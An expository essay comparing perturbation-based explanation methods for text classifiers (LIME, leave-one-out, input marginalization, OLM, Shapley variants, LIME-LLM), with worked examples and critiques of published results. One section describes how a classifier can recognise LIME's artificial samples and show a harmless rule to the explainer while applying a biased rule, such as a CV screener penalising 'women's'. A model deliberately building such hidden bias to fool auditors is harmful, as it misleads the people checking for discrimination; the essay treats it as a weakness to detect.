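Stable scores can still be wrong if a weighted sum of words describes the classifier poorly. In "The film is not bad", all the positive evidence comes from the combination of "not" and "bad". With equal weights over all the masks, LIME gives "not" a score of 2 and "bad" a score of 0, and taking more samples won't change these scores. The surrogate's poor fit is a warning sign, as it explains only half of the variance in the classifier's log-odds (R² = 0.5), compared with 97% for "It is great fun".

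lime returns the R² with each explanation. eli5 goes a step further and tests the surrogate on generated texts that it kept out of the fit. Its documentation works through a message about kidney stones, which a classifier assigns to a medical newsgroup with a probability of 0.995. The surrogate chose the same label as the classifier on 98.6% of the held-out texts, with nearer texts counting for more. The KL divergence, which measures the gap between two sets of probabilities and is 0 for a perfect match, was 0.02. As a direct test, the developers then deleted six of the highlighted words, including "kidney", "stones" and "pain", and the medical probability fell to 0.376.

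Next they built a classifier that labels a text "medical" if it contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. LIME found "medication" but could not represent the odd length. This failure showed in the held-out scores, with an accuracy of 79% and a divergence of 0.33. When they added whether the length was odd or even to the surrogate's features, accuracy rose to 100%.

The most worrying test is the last, which applied LIME to a classifier that works on runs of four or five characters, not words. LIME still returned a plausible list of words, with 92% accuracy and a divergence of 0.02, practically the same divergence as in the good case. The sampler only removed whole words, so the held-out texts could not expose the mistake. Sampling by character showed that only the first part of "medication" mattered, but the overall result was noisy. Accuracy was 56% with 5,000 samples and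 86% with 50,000.

A poor held-out score is good evidence that something is wrong, but a good score shows only that the surrogate can reproduce the classifier's output on that kind of damaged text. According to the eli5 documentation, the score can be high simply because the generated texts are all too easy, or because the kernel is so narrow that hardly any of them get much weight.

### Classifiers that recognise the samples

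Someone who wants to hide how a classifier works can exploit the difference between real inputs and the artificial ones that LIME generates. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to tell the two apart. Their classifier used a biased rule on real inputs and a harmless rule on inputs that the detector flagged as artificial. In tests on tabular data, such as credit records, LIME's explanations pointed to harmless features while race or gender decided the real cases.

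Hiding a text classifier's bias from LIME should be easy, because texts with half their words missing are easy to detect. For example, a CV screener could reject every intact CV containing "women's", but accept damaged CVs only if they contain "experienced". Nearly all of LIME's samples are damaged, so LIME would attribute the screener's decisions entirely to "experienced" and not to "women's". Runs with different seeds would give the same explanation, and LIME's linear model would fit the samples very well.

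Users could still expose the trick by comparing the classifier's actual output with the surrogate's estimate for the original text, which lime also returns. For a CV containing both words, the surrogate would predict acceptance while the classifier rejects it. But for a CV that both rules accept, the two numbers would match, so the comparison would reveal nothing. Leave-one-out is open to the same trick if the detector can recognise a text with one word missing.

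## Replacing a word with alternatives a language model finds likely

With input marginalization, the classifier never has to process a gap or a placeholder, because a language model supplies plausible words for the position. Kim and colleagues calculate a token's score in five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the full text x and note the probability f(x) of the chosen label.
2. Hide the token at position i behind BERT's mask token and run BERT, which gives a probability p(w) to each of the 30,522 tokens w in its vocabulary.
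3. Put each candidate w into position i in turn, run the classifier on the filled text, and note the output f(x with w).
4. Average these outputs, weighting each one by p(w).
5. Convert f(x) and the average to log-odds, and subtract the second from the first.

As a formula, the score of token i is

a_i = log-odds(f(x)) − log-odds( Σ_w p(w) · f(x with w) )

In practice they skip candidates with a probability of 0.00001 or less. The original word usually stays in the sum, often with the highest probability, because BERT predicts candidates only from the surrounding words.

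The second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" scored 2.5 when replaced with a padding symbol, but it scores much lower when replaced with alternatives a language model finds likely. Even "not", the most damaging replacement Kim's team show, lowers the average output by only about 0.001. If every other candidate left the output at its original 0.979, the comma would score 0.07.

The first invented classifier shows the same improvement. Its grammar rule responds only to deletions, so replacing "is" with "was" in "It is great fun" leaves the log-odds at 3, and "is" scores 0. For "great", suppose the language model offers three candidates:

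| Candidate | Probability | Classifier's output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.444 |
| good | 0.3 | 0.889 | 0.267 |
| no | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Average | | | 0.751 |

An average of 0.751 is 1.59 in log-odds, so "great" scores 3 − 1.59 = 1.41. For "fun", suppose the candidates are "fun" with a probability of 0.4 and "news" with 0.6. "It is great news" has log-odds of 1, and "fun" scores 1.37. The three methods then compare as follows:

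| Word | Leave-one-out | LIME, equal weights | Input marginalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| is | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| great | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| fun | 2 | 2 | 1.37 |

The grammar words no longer get any points. But the scores of the other two words now depend on the candidates' probabilities, which do not depend on the classifier. These scores also depend on the order of the last two steps. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would give "great" a score of exactly 1.

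Replacement doesn't help with redundant words. In "A great, superb film", the second invented classifier's output stays the same whatever replaces "great", because "superb" is still there. Both words score 0, as they did with leave-one-out.

### OLM

Harbecke and Alt had published nearly the same method, called OLM (occlusion and language modelling), six months earlier. OLM draws 100 words from BERT's probabilities and averages the classifier's outputs over them, whereas Kim's team go through a list of candidates. OLM also subtracts plain probabilities, so "great" would score 0.889 − 0.751 = 0.138. Sampling adds some noise, since 100 draws have a 13% chance of missing a candidate with a probability of 0.02.

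A variant, OLM-S, measures the standard deviation of the outputs instead of comparing their average with the original output. At the position of "great", the standard deviation is 0.28. This value doesn't depend on the word actually there, so "It is no fun" would get the same value at that position. OLM-S shows how much the choice of word could matter, which is useful when the word itself scores close to 0.

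Their example is a review that reads "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a RoBERTa classifier correctly labelled negative. "Forced" got a high score from OLM and OLM-S but not from any of the five other methods they tried, including deletion. The replacements "cold", "old" and "low" left the probability of "negative" at about 1, while "warm", "beautiful" and "sweet" cut it to less than 0.001. Deleting "forced" could not have shown that a kind opening word would reverse the decision. (A classifier that finds "warm, familiar and thoroughly condescending" positive has a problem, but that is what an explanation should bring out.)

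Harbecke and Alt also defend OLM with axioms, which are conditions that a good explanation method should meet. They introduce one called class zero-sum, which requires a word's scores for all the labels to add up to 0. If "great" adds 0.138 to "positive", it must subtract 0.138 from "negative". A method that meets this axiom can't also meet completeness, a popular axiom that requires the scores of all the words to add up to the prediction. Under class zero-sum, the total over all words and labels is 0, but the predictions for all labels add up to 1.

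OLM meets three other axioms:

- Implementation invariance: two models with the same output for every input get the same explanations.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its explanations are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Sensitivity-1: a word's score is the change in the prediction when that word is occluded.

Plain deletion also satisfies all four axioms, so they give no reason to prefer OLM to it. They do distinguish OLM from Kim's version, which uses log-odds and therefore violates linearity and, with three or more labels, class zero-sum. The case for OLM over deletion depends on the argument that a classifier should only be given likely text.

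OLM and deletion give different results, with an average correlation of 0.60 for judging how two sentences relate, 0.52 for film sentiment and 0.25 for grammatical acceptability. Harbecke and Alt take this as evidence that resampling adds something distinctive. It may, but a low correlation can't show which method is closer to the truth.

### The language model's part in the score

Kim's team tested whether averaging lowers the scores of neutral words, using film reviews in which people had tagged the words as positive, neutral or negative. Across 500 explanations, neutral words had an average score of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with the padding symbol. In a separate test on 100 sentences, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 72% of the positive words with input marginalization and 64% with the padding symbol.

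This fits the comma example, in which damaged text inflates the scores of irrelevant words. But another possible reason is that BERT can easily guess many neutral words, such as "of" and "the", and averaging gives easily guessed words low scores even if the classifier relies on them. The tags also record which words carry sentiment for people, and the classifier may have relied on different ones.

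The results depend on the language model too. Kim's team explained the same BERT classifier with four sources of candidates:

| Source of the probabilities | Result |
|---|---|
| Every token equally likely | Failed to give accurate explanations |
| Each token's overall frequency in the training data | Slightly clearer, still misleading |
| Ordinary BERT | Found the important words, but gave "film" 0.256 and "movie" 0.631 |
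| BERT trained further on film reviews | "film" fell to 0.007 and "movie" to 0.321 |

They consider the last explanations the most reasonable, since "film" and "movie" shouldn't indicate much about whether a review is positive. But the classifier itself hadn't changed. A BERT trained on many film reviews presumably predicts "film" more easily, and that alone would lower the word's score. It's hard to tell from this experiment whether the further training removed an error from the explanations or hid the classifier's real reliance on these words.

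In his thesis, Harbecke describes a task for which BERT is clearly the wrong language model. The classifier has to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and BERT nearly always suggests words that make it acceptable. "The person confessed responsible" is unacceptable, but BERT corrects it by replacing "confessed" with "was" or "is", so "confessed" gets a high score. An acceptable sentence mostly stays acceptable after a replacement, so its words get low scores. Among sentences that the classifier labelled correctly with a probability of at least 0.9, the average score was 0.275 in unacceptable sentences and 0.038 in acceptable ones. The dataset contains many unacceptable sentences that BERT would almost never produce, so the method averages over texts that don't represent the dataset. Deletion has the opposite bias, because it easily makes an acceptable sentence unacceptable.

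### Words that the context gives away

The biggest problem with input marginalization appears when the language model accurately predicts the word being scored. Suppose it gives "great" a probability of 0.98 and "no" a probability of 0.02. The average output rises to 0.875, and the score of "great" falls from 1.41 to 0.19. The classifier hasn't changed, and replacing "great" with "no" still lowers its log-odds by 5.

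A little algebra shows what happened. Let q be the probability of the original word and m the average output over all the other candidates. On the probability scale, the score is

f(x) − [ q · f(x) + (1 − q) · m ] = (1 − q) · ( f(x) − m )

The first factor depends only on the language model. The second measures how much the classifier's output changes when another word replaces the original. If q is 0.98, the score can't exceed 0.02 for any classifier.

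Pham and colleagues measured how often this happens. They hid one word at a time and checked whether BERT's first guess was the original:

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Guessed correctly, all words | Guessed correctly, words people marked as important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 20 | 49% | 41% |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 24 | 59% | 43% |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 299 | 65% | 69% |

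When BERT guessed a word correctly, its average probability for that word was between 0.81 and 0.86, so a typical such word can score at most about 0.19. The problem affects a large share of the words that matter, and it seems to get worse in longer texts, which offer more clues.

In one of their examples, people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff in the first sentence and cars for racing in the second. The classifier correctly labels the pair a contradiction, and the balloons are an obvious reason. But "hot", "air" and "balloons" are each easy to predict from the other two, with probabilities of 0.9997, 0.988 and 0.963, so all three score close to 0. No other word gets the credit instead.

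Pham's team overstate slightly when they write that such words always score near zero regardless of the classifier. Their limit of 0.19 applies to plain probabilities, but Kim's method uses log-odds. Suppose a word has a q of 0.81, the classifier labels the text with a probability of 0.999, and every other candidate would lower that probability to 0. The average is then 0.809, a fall of 0.19 in probability but of 7.9 points in log-odds. A predictable word can therefore get a large score when the classifier is very confident, but only if the alternatives sharply lower the probability.

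### Randomising the classifier

If the language model does so much of the work, the scores may not change much when the classifier does. Pham's team checked this with a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, in which researchers scramble part of a trained model and see whether its explanations change. They replaced the weights of the final layer with random values in three film-review classifiers and three sentence-pair classifiers:

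| Measure | Leave-one-out | Input marginalization |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that changed sign, film reviews | 71.41% | 62.27% |
| Scores that changed sign, sentence pairs | 56.07% | 49.57% |
| Average change in the score, film reviews | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Average change in the score, sentence pairs | 0.26 | 0.16 |

They conclude that input marginalization is less sensitive to the classifier, which they consider a flaw, but the sign changes are weak evidence for this conclusion. If the new scores were unrelated to the old ones, and positive and negative scores were equally common, about half the signs would change, so it isn't clear that 71% is better than 62%. The standard deviations, between 17 and 22 percentage points, are also larger than the differences between the methods.

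The change in the size of the scores is more convincing, but only for sentence pairs. Input marginalization's scores for film reviews started smaller, with an average size of 0.17 against 0.22 for leave-one-out, so they had less room to change. For sentence pairs, both methods started at 0.15, and the leave-one-out scores still changed more. However, Pham's team averaged over only BERT's ten most likely candidates, and on film reviews the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.72 with those of the original procedure.

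The balloons example is clearer than the averages. After each of three randomisations of the classifier's last layer, "hot", "air" and "balloons" still scored close to 0. We can't learn much about a classifier from an explanation that stays the same when its last layer is random.

### Leaving out the original word

The obvious repair is to drop the original word from the candidates and average over the rest. For the invented classifier, that gives:

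| Language model's candidates | Score of "great", original included | Score of "great", original left out |
|---|---|---|
| great 0.5, good 0.3, no 0.2 | 1.41 | 2.33 |
| great 0.98, no 0.02 | 0.19 | 5 |

This repair removes the near-zero score, but Pham's team reject it. They argue that when BERT assigns the original word a probability near 1, all the other candidates together have a probability of practically 0, so the replacements would be implausible. The classifier would again receive out-of-distribution text, which the method was meant to prevent.

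This is a good objection for "hot", where the runner-up is "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001, and would produce the odd phrase "compressed air balloon". It's much weaker for a typical word that BERT guesses correctly, because the average probability of such a word is 0.82, which leaves 0.18 for the alternatives. An unlikely word can also make an ordinary sentence, such as "It is no fun", even if the language model gives another word a higher probability.

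The better objection is that the repaired score can depend on a tiny part of the language model's probabilities. In the second row of the table, the language model gives the last 2% to "no", and "great" scores 5. If it gave that 2% to "good" instead, "great" would score 0. There is no reason to trust BERT's probabilities for unlikely candidates that much.

On the probability scale, the repaired score is the original score divided by 1 − q. Reporting q with the score therefore lets readers calculate both versions. It also lets them distinguish a word that the classifier ignores from a word that is predictable from its context, which they can't do from the score alone.

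### What the score estimates

Harbecke knew that OLM gives predictable words low scores and didn't regard this as an error. He argues that OLM measures how much information relevant to the classification a word adds to the rest of the text. If a language model can guess the word from its context, the word adds almost none, so its score should be near 0.

The method compares a word with what a reader of the other words would have expected, so only a surprising word can score far from 0. With the first set of candidates, "great" and "good" would each score 0.138 in the third position, and "no" would score −0.551. Weighted by the words' probabilities, these scores add up to 0.

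Comparing a word with likely alternatives can produce scores that look wrong. In "good film, but very glum", which the classifier labelled positive with a probability of 0.98, OLM gave "glum" a positive score because some likely alternatives were worse. Out of 100 samples for that position, 26 were "bad", and substituting "bad" lowered the probability of "positive" to 0.003. Kim's team found a similar case in a negative review, where "bit" weakened "disappointing" in comparison with stronger words like "very". Replacing "bit" with a padding symbol didn't reveal this effect.

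However, BERT uses what "the context already provides" to infer the missing word, and the classifier may be unable to do this. The invented classifier can't infer "great" from "It is … fun", since its log-odds fall by 2 when the word is removed. The score is best understood as the surprise of an observer who knows how the classifier behaves, has BERT's knowledge of English, and then sees the missing word. This makes it less suitable for finding which words trigger the classifier's rules, because it relies on knowledge of English that the classifier may lack.

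### True to the model or true to the data

A similar dispute exists over Shapley values for tabular data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to fill in a missing feature. The observational method draws values that usually occur with the known features, while the interventional method ignores the known features and draws from the missing feature's overall distribution. Both give the same result if the features are independent.

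For text, the observational approach fills the gap with BERT's candidates, and the interventional approach draws words by their overall frequency. Suppose "great" and "good" make up 2% of all words and "no" makes up 1%. Under the interventional approach, most of the texts would then be like "It is table fun", with log-odds of 1, and "great" would score 2.00, the same as when it is deleted. This score matches the value the classifier's rules assign to "great", but computing it requires running the classifier on gibberish. Kim et al. used a second language model that drew words this way and found its explanations misleading.

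The argument for the interventional way is that an explanation shouldn't credit features the model doesn't use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum made this objection in 2019, as did Sundararajan and Najmi. Chen's team trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). The observational Shapley values still gave BMI some credit, because it is correlated with the features the model did use.

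Chen's team think the choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they explained a model that predicted whether borrowers would default, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by interventional values than by observational ones. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs an explanation that is true to the model. In another experiment, the team simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. With observational values, they found more of the 40, because these values spread credit to genes correlated with the ones the model had picked. A biologist cares about the genes rather than one particular model, so an explanation that is true to the data is better here. The team think most explanations are of the first kind, which should be true to the model.

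Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue more firmly for observational values. They point out that many models can agree on all realistic inputs and differ only on unrealistic ones. Interventional values can give such models different explanations, and someone can exploit this to hide a bias. Frye's team trained a model to predict income from census data, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the original in 98.5% of cases, but its interventional value for sex was 0. The observational values were similar for both models.

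Frye's team also argues that interventional values don't even show how a model works, because nobody controls what a neural network does with inputs unlike its training data. In a test with artificial data, they built outliers whose first five features broke the usual pattern, so those five should have ranked highest. The interventional values ranked some other feature among the top five in a quarter to two thirds of cases, depending on the noise. The observational values did so much less often, but the team knew the exact distribution of the data, which nobody knows for English.

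Covert and colleagues also favor the observational approach. They show that it is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the axioms of probability, and prove that, under certain conditions, it lets explanations measure the information each feature carries. Lundberg and Lee co-wrote both this paper and the one by Chen's team.

These arguments don't apply directly to input marginalization, which changes only one word at a time and so covers only the case where all the other words are known. Shapley values also cover cases where other features are unknown.

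The first is that a word the classifier ignores can't get undeserved credit, as BMI did. The classifier's output is the same for every candidate replacement, so the word scores exactly 0. The error here is instead that a word the classifier does use can lose nearly all its credit.

Input marginalization could also conceal a classifier's explicit dependence on sex, although Frye's team show that observational Shapley values can expose a hidden one. Suppose a CV screener marks down any CV containing "her". If "she" appears earlier in the same sentence, BERT will guess "her" with near certainty and the word will score almost 0, whereas deleting it would reveal the problem immediately.

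Input marginalization still has one of the benefits, which is that it gives the same scores to classifiers that agree on every complete sentence, as long as the language model suggests sensible words. For example, removing the rule about deleted words from the first invented classifier doesn't change its output on any complete sentence, so both versions get the same scores. Leave-one-out gives "It" 1 point in one version and 0 in the other. Identical scores are more useful if the classifier will only receive complete sentences. A classifier that behaves well only when it detects damaged text would also be much less able to detect the texts that BERT has filled in, because they are usually complete sentences.

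### A causal reading

Pham's team describe the score in causal terms, using Judea Pearl's framework. The treatment is keeping a word rather than removing it realistically, and the score estimates its effect on the classifier's output. They call input marginalization the closest estimate of this effect in language processing, and say leave-one-out is biased because it relies on a single unrealistic text.

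Each change in the output is an effect of changing the word. On the probability scale, the score is a weighted average of these effects, so it correctly measures how much the output would change, on average, if someone replaced the word with a random draw from BERT's candidates.

Calling this draw a removal is harder to justify, because when q is 0.98, 98% of the texts meant to lack "great" still contain it. Similarly, a drug trial in which 98% of the control group took the drug would find almost no effect, but that wouldn't show that the drug doesn't work. Dividing the score by 1 − q corrects for this, much as statisticians correct for patients who don't follow their assigned treatment.

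The weights are also a problem, because BERT learned them by observing which words appear together. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) distinguishes between observing a feature's value and setting it. If two features are correlated only because they share a cause, setting one has no effect on the other. In the paper's linear example, the causal values then equal the values that ignore the correlation, but they equal the observational values if the two features influence each other.

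Both situations occur in a review. "Great" and "fun" tend to appear together because the reviewer liked the film, and this shared cause would favour using overall word frequencies as weights. But the reviewer chose "is" to agree with "It", so one word influenced the other. No single causal structure fits a whole sentence, and BERT's probabilities mix the two kinds of connection.

Even with the right weights, the method would only measure the effect of changing one word while the rest of the text stays fixed. This differs from the effect of the reviewer having a different opinion, because a reviewer who disliked the film would have changed other words too. Harbecke mentions a smaller version of this problem. A preposition often depends on the verb before it, so if the preposition stays, BERT's replacements are limited to verbs that go with it, and better alternatives that need a different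 preposition are never tested on the classifier.

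## Filling many gaps at once with generated text

Input marginalization fills one gap at a time, but LIME deletes about half the words in a text. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one word lowered the accuracy of three BERT classifiers by 1 to 5 percentage points, while LIME's deletions lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Some of this loss comes from missing information, since even a person would misjudge some reviews with half the words gone. But if the rest comes from broken grammar, filling the gaps should help LIME more than it helps leave-one-out.

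LIME stays the same except that a language model, the generator, fills the gaps before the classifier runs. A 0 in the mask now means the generator chose the word in that position. A word's score therefore compares the original word with whatever the generator wrote in its place.

The first invented classifier shows what this does to "It is great fun". With the candidates from the last section, the likeliest word in place of "great" is "great" itself, and the likeliest in place of "fun" is "news". Suppose the generator always picks the likeliest word, writes "about time" when both words are missing, and replaces "It" and "is" with harmless alternatives:

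| Kept from "great fun" | Text after filling | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| great, fun | It is great fun | 3 |
| great | It is great news | 1 |
| fun | It is great fun | 3 |
| neither | It is about time | −1 |

With equal weights for all masks, "It" and "is" score 0, as they did with input marginalization. But "great" scores 1 and "fun" scores 3, although the classifier's rules give them 2 points each. The generator put "great" back whenever "fun" was still there, so hiding "great" made no difference in those texts. If the generator had written "no" instead, "great" would score 3.5 and "fun" would score 0.5.

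A filler can also restore the meaning without restoring the word, as "good" would here. This is likely in a long review, where the remaining words reveal the reviewer's opinion. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) describe a similar problem with images in *POMELO*. Randomly chosen patches rarely cover every part of a feature that is spread across a picture, so they let their generator alter the whole picture.

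Several fillers also have to fit each other. Suppose two gaps follow "The film is" in a review, and the only likely endings are "not bad" and "very good", each with a probability of 0.5. BERT gives separate probabilities for each gap, so drawing the two words separately produces "not good" or "very bad" half the time. The third invented classifier gives log-odds of 2 to both likely endings and −2 to the other two. The average therefore falls from 2 to 0, even though all four sentences are grammatical.

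Filling the gaps one after another lets BERT take earlier choices into account when it predicts later ones. But this requires a separate run of BERT for each gap, and the order can affect the result. Averaging over every combination, as input marginalization does for one gap, is infeasible because ten candidates for each of ten gaps make ten billion texts.

### BERT's top candidate

Pham and colleagues tried the simplest version, which puts BERT's top candidate in every gap. They used 1,000 masks per text and found that filling the gaps all at once gave similar results to filling them one at a time.

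They justify ignoring the other candidates partly by the top candidate's high probability, which averages at least 0.81. But that average covers only single gaps that BERT filled correctly, and BERT must usually be much less certain when half the words are missing.

They compared the new version with ordinary LIME in retraining tests, which remove the highest-scoring words from every film review, train new classifiers on what is left, and measure their accuracy. Lower accuracy is better, because it means that the removed words were informative. The classifiers reached 92.6% with nothing removed. In each cell below, the first number is for ordinary LIME and the second for LIME with BERT filling:

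| How the test removes words | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 75.5 / 74.0 | 75.3 / 72.2 | 77.5 / 70.8 |
| Replaces them using BERT | 78.1 / 74.1 | 73.4 / 70.4 | 70.6 / 70.5 |
| Replaces them using BERT trained further on reviews | 78.8 / 75.8 | 74.5 / 71.3 | 72.2 / 68.8 |

BERT filling does better in all nine comparisons, mostly by 3 or 4 points. The largest difference, 6.6 points, is a bit suspicious because it depends on accuracy rising when the test deleted more of the words that ordinary LIME ranked highest.

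Two of the three tests also fill gaps with BERT, which could bias them towards a method that does the same. Ademi and colleagues found this kind of bias in a measure for image explanations. But the first test deletes words, so any bias there should favour ordinary LIME, and BERT filling still does better.

Filling the gaps didn't bring LIME's explanations any closer to the words that people had marked as important. Ordinary LIME had an F1 score of 0.568 and the filled version 0.557, where F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Training BERT further on film reviews didn't change the filled version's score, but it had barely improved BERT's guesses, so this was a weak test of whether a better generator would help.

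These results are compatible, because a word can help a newly trained classifier predict the label even if a person wouldn't highlight it.

### LLiMe's paraphrases

BERT fills gaps without taking the classifier into account, so nearly all of the resulting texts may get the same label. In *LLiMe*, Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of ordinary LIME, whose samples are only subsets of the original words and may not represent all the labels. In their method, a large language model writes the samples and can use new words. The classifier guides the generation so that the set includes texts with every label. LLiMe also looks for the edits that most affect the classifier's decision and uses them to produce a counterfactual explanation.

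The same four authors described an earlier version in *Large Language Models-Based Local Explanations of Text Classifiers* (2025). They report that it beat well-known competitors on three measures, including comprehensiveness (how far the classifier's output moves when the highest-scoring words are removed) and sufficiency (how well those words alone preserve the output).

Mihaila and colleagues object that LLiMe's generator paraphrases freely, so a single sample may change the vocabulary, grammar and tone at once. The linear model then can't separate the effects of these changes. In an extreme case, every paraphrase of "It is great fun" might be something like "What a bore", which drops all four words and lowers the first invented classifier's output from 3 to −1. Since the four words always disappear together, LIME's ridge penalty splits the 4-point drop equally among them, and "It" gets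 the same weight as "great".

### LIME-LLM's controlled filling

Mihaila and colleagues designed LIME-LLM to keep these changes apart. The generator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes one text for each mask. It has to copy the unmasked words exactly and may only write in the gaps. Each explanation uses 20 texts of two kinds:

- Ten "neutral" texts, in which the generator has to preserve the label that the classifier gave the original.
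- Ten "boundary" texts, in which it has to push the classifier towards a different label. The masks for these favour words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words.

The prompt for the boundary texts forbids synonyms for the important words, because the generator might otherwise replace "terrible" with "poor" instead of something like "great". This prevents the generator from restoring the deleted meaning, but for the neutral texts it is practically instructed to do so.

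For the first invented classifier, a neutral text might be "It is good fun", which leaves the log-odds at 3, and a boundary text might be "It is no fun", which lowers them to −2. "Great" could therefore score anything from 0 to 5, depending on how often each kind of text hides it. Since the boundary masks tend to hide important words, the score would probably be closer to 5. But 3 of those 5 points come from the word "no", which the generator added because it was instructed to make the text negative.

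LIME-LLM also changes how LIME weights its samples. It averages two measures of each sample's similarity to the original text, one based on shared words and the other on sentence embeddings.

Twenty samples are very few for a regression; the lime package would use 5,000. A 20-word review has 20 weights to estimate, so many different sets of scores can fit the samples almost equally well, and the regression's penalty determines which set it returns. Mihaila's team argue that controlled texts are more informative than random ones. That may be true, but the scores then depend heavily on who controls the texts and how.

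### Results on 150 texts

Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on 50 film reviews, 50 hateful or offensive posts from the HateXplain dataset, and 50 ungrammatical sentences from CoLA, a dataset of grammatical judgements. For each text, they compared the scores with the words people had marked as the reason for the label.

Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one. A random ranking gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. They also report PR-AUC, which depends more on whether the very highest-scoring words are marked ones. Besides LIME and LLiMe, they compared it with a version of SHAP and with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one and needs access to the model's internals. Each cell gives ROC-AUC first and PR-AUC second:

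| Method | Film reviews | Hateful posts | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 / 0.366 | 0.336 / 0.234 | 0.255 / 0.210 |
| SHAP | 0.529 / 0.455 | 0.521 / 0.415 | 0.544 / 0.393 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 / 0.483 | 0.579 / 0.491 | 0.540 / 0.402 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 / 0.299 | 0.480 / 0.312 | 0.391 / 0.261 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 / 0.425 | 0.627 / 0.485 | 0.598 / 0.457 |

LIME-LLM has the highest ROC-AUC on all three datasets. The LIME-LLM paper reports improvements over LIME of 34%, 87% and 135%, but the last two are so large largely because LIME scored far below the 0.5 expected from random rankings, with 0.255 for grammar and 0.336 for hateful posts. Reversing LIME's rankings would give 0.745 and 0.664, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores.

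The paper attributes the poor results to deletion, on the grounds that broken text gives no signal about grammar and that deleting a slur makes a post nonsensical. But a method with no signal should score about 0.5, not 0.255, and SHAP, which also deletes words, scored 0.544 on the same sentences.

A result this far below 0.5 looks like a sign error. By default, the lime package explains the label numbered 1, which in CoLA's usual numbering means "acceptable". Every test sentence was unacceptable, so the default would give negative scores to the words that count towards "unacceptable". On film reviews, split evenly between positive and negative, the same mistake would reverse half of the rankings and pull the average towards 0.5, which is consistent with LIME's score of 0.510 there. This is only a guess, but readers can't rely much on the percentages until someone rules it out. Against SHAP,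 LIME-LLM's improvements are 29%, 20% and 10%.

LIME-LLM's advantage over Integrated Gradients is less clear. On film reviews it is 0.016 in ROC-AUC, measured on 50 texts. The reported error margin for LIME is about 0.003, but this only covers LIME's random sampling, not the choice of texts, and the results table gives no margin for LIME-LLM. Integrated Gradients has a higher PR-AUC than LIME-LLM on film reviews and hateful posts, and SHAP also has a higher one on film reviews. The paper's explanation is that fluent filling tends to change whole phrases, so the credit spreads to neighbouring words that people didn't mark.

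The results also depend on the generator. With GPT-4.1 in place of Claude, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.681 to 0.578 on film reviews and from 0.627 to 0.550 on hateful posts, both below Integrated Gradients. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better than Claude on film reviews and hateful posts but worse on grammar. The authors also say that combining the two similarity measures consistently improves the results, but in their experiments this held only for hateful posts. Shared words alone did better on grammar (0.622), and sentence embeddings alone on film reviews (0.697).

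The bigger problem is that they measured agreement with human highlights and called it fidelity. Such agreement is plausibility, and a method can achieve it without revealing anything about the classifier. Their own appendix shows this. They asked a Claude model to label texts and highlight the words that justified its label, without showing it the classifier's output. Its F1 against human highlights was 0.66 for film reviews and 0.88 for grammar, though F1 isn't comparable with ROC-AUC.

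### The generator's own opinion

LIME-LLM's scores could therefore come partly from Claude's understanding of the task. Claude can't invent the scores, because the classifier still supplies every output, but the choice of texts determines which differences the linear model can find.

A hypothetical classifier starts at log-odds of −2, adds 4 if "Friday" is present, and ignores everything else. It labels "A great film for Friday" positive, with log-odds of 2. Ordinary LIME with equal weights correctly gives "Friday" 4 points and every other word 0. If the masks always hide "great" and "Friday" together, a generator meant to produce negative text might write "A dreadful film for Monday". The output then falls by 4 points, the linear model splits the drop equally between the two words, and "great" gets 2 points even though the classifier ignores it. If the masks never hide "Friday", because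 nobody would expect it to matter, the output never changes and the explanation misses the cue.

Mihaila and colleagues had the generator copy the unmasked words exactly, which limits what it can change, and produce one text for each mask, which makes the changes easier to trace. They adjusted the prompts using only training data and froze them before the final test. They also replaced Claude with GPT-4.1 and Gemini to check that the gains didn't depend on one model.

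The precautions mainly protect against tuning the method to the test texts. They don't show whether the scores come from the classifier or the generator. All three generators have learned patterns of praise, slurs and bad grammar, so they could all add the same bias to the scores.

Tuning the prompts may have made this worse. The training data for film reviews and grammar had no human highlights, so a Claude model wrote them, and the researchers adjusted the prompts on these examples. The test highlights may not be entirely independent of language models either. According to the main text, two people labelled the test sets independently, but according to the appendix, they verified highlights written by a language model.

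Testing only on texts that the classifier had labelled correctly also hides the problem. These texts were chosen because the aim was to explain the classifier's valid reasoning rather than its mistakes. On such texts, the labels from the classifier, the generator and the human annotators all match, probably for many of the same reasons. The generator's influence on an explanation would be much easier to spot in texts that the classifier got wrong.

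Researchers could use a planted cue to test whether a method explains the classifier or reflects the generator's own associations between words and sentiment. They could add "Friday" to most of the positive reviews in a training set and few of the negative ones, train a classifier, and check that adding or removing the word changes its decisions. They would then use the method to explain scathing reviews that the classifier labels positive because they mention "Friday". The method should rank "Friday" first if it explains the classifier, and the sentiment words first if it reflects the generator's associations. Repeating the test without the label instructions, and then with random masks, would show which part of LIME-LLM produced the result.

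A simpler check would run LIME-LLM on a classifier trained on randomly shuffled labels, since that training gives it no basis for treating sentiment words differently from other words. If the explanations still matched human highlights better than chance, the match would have to come from the generator or the masks.

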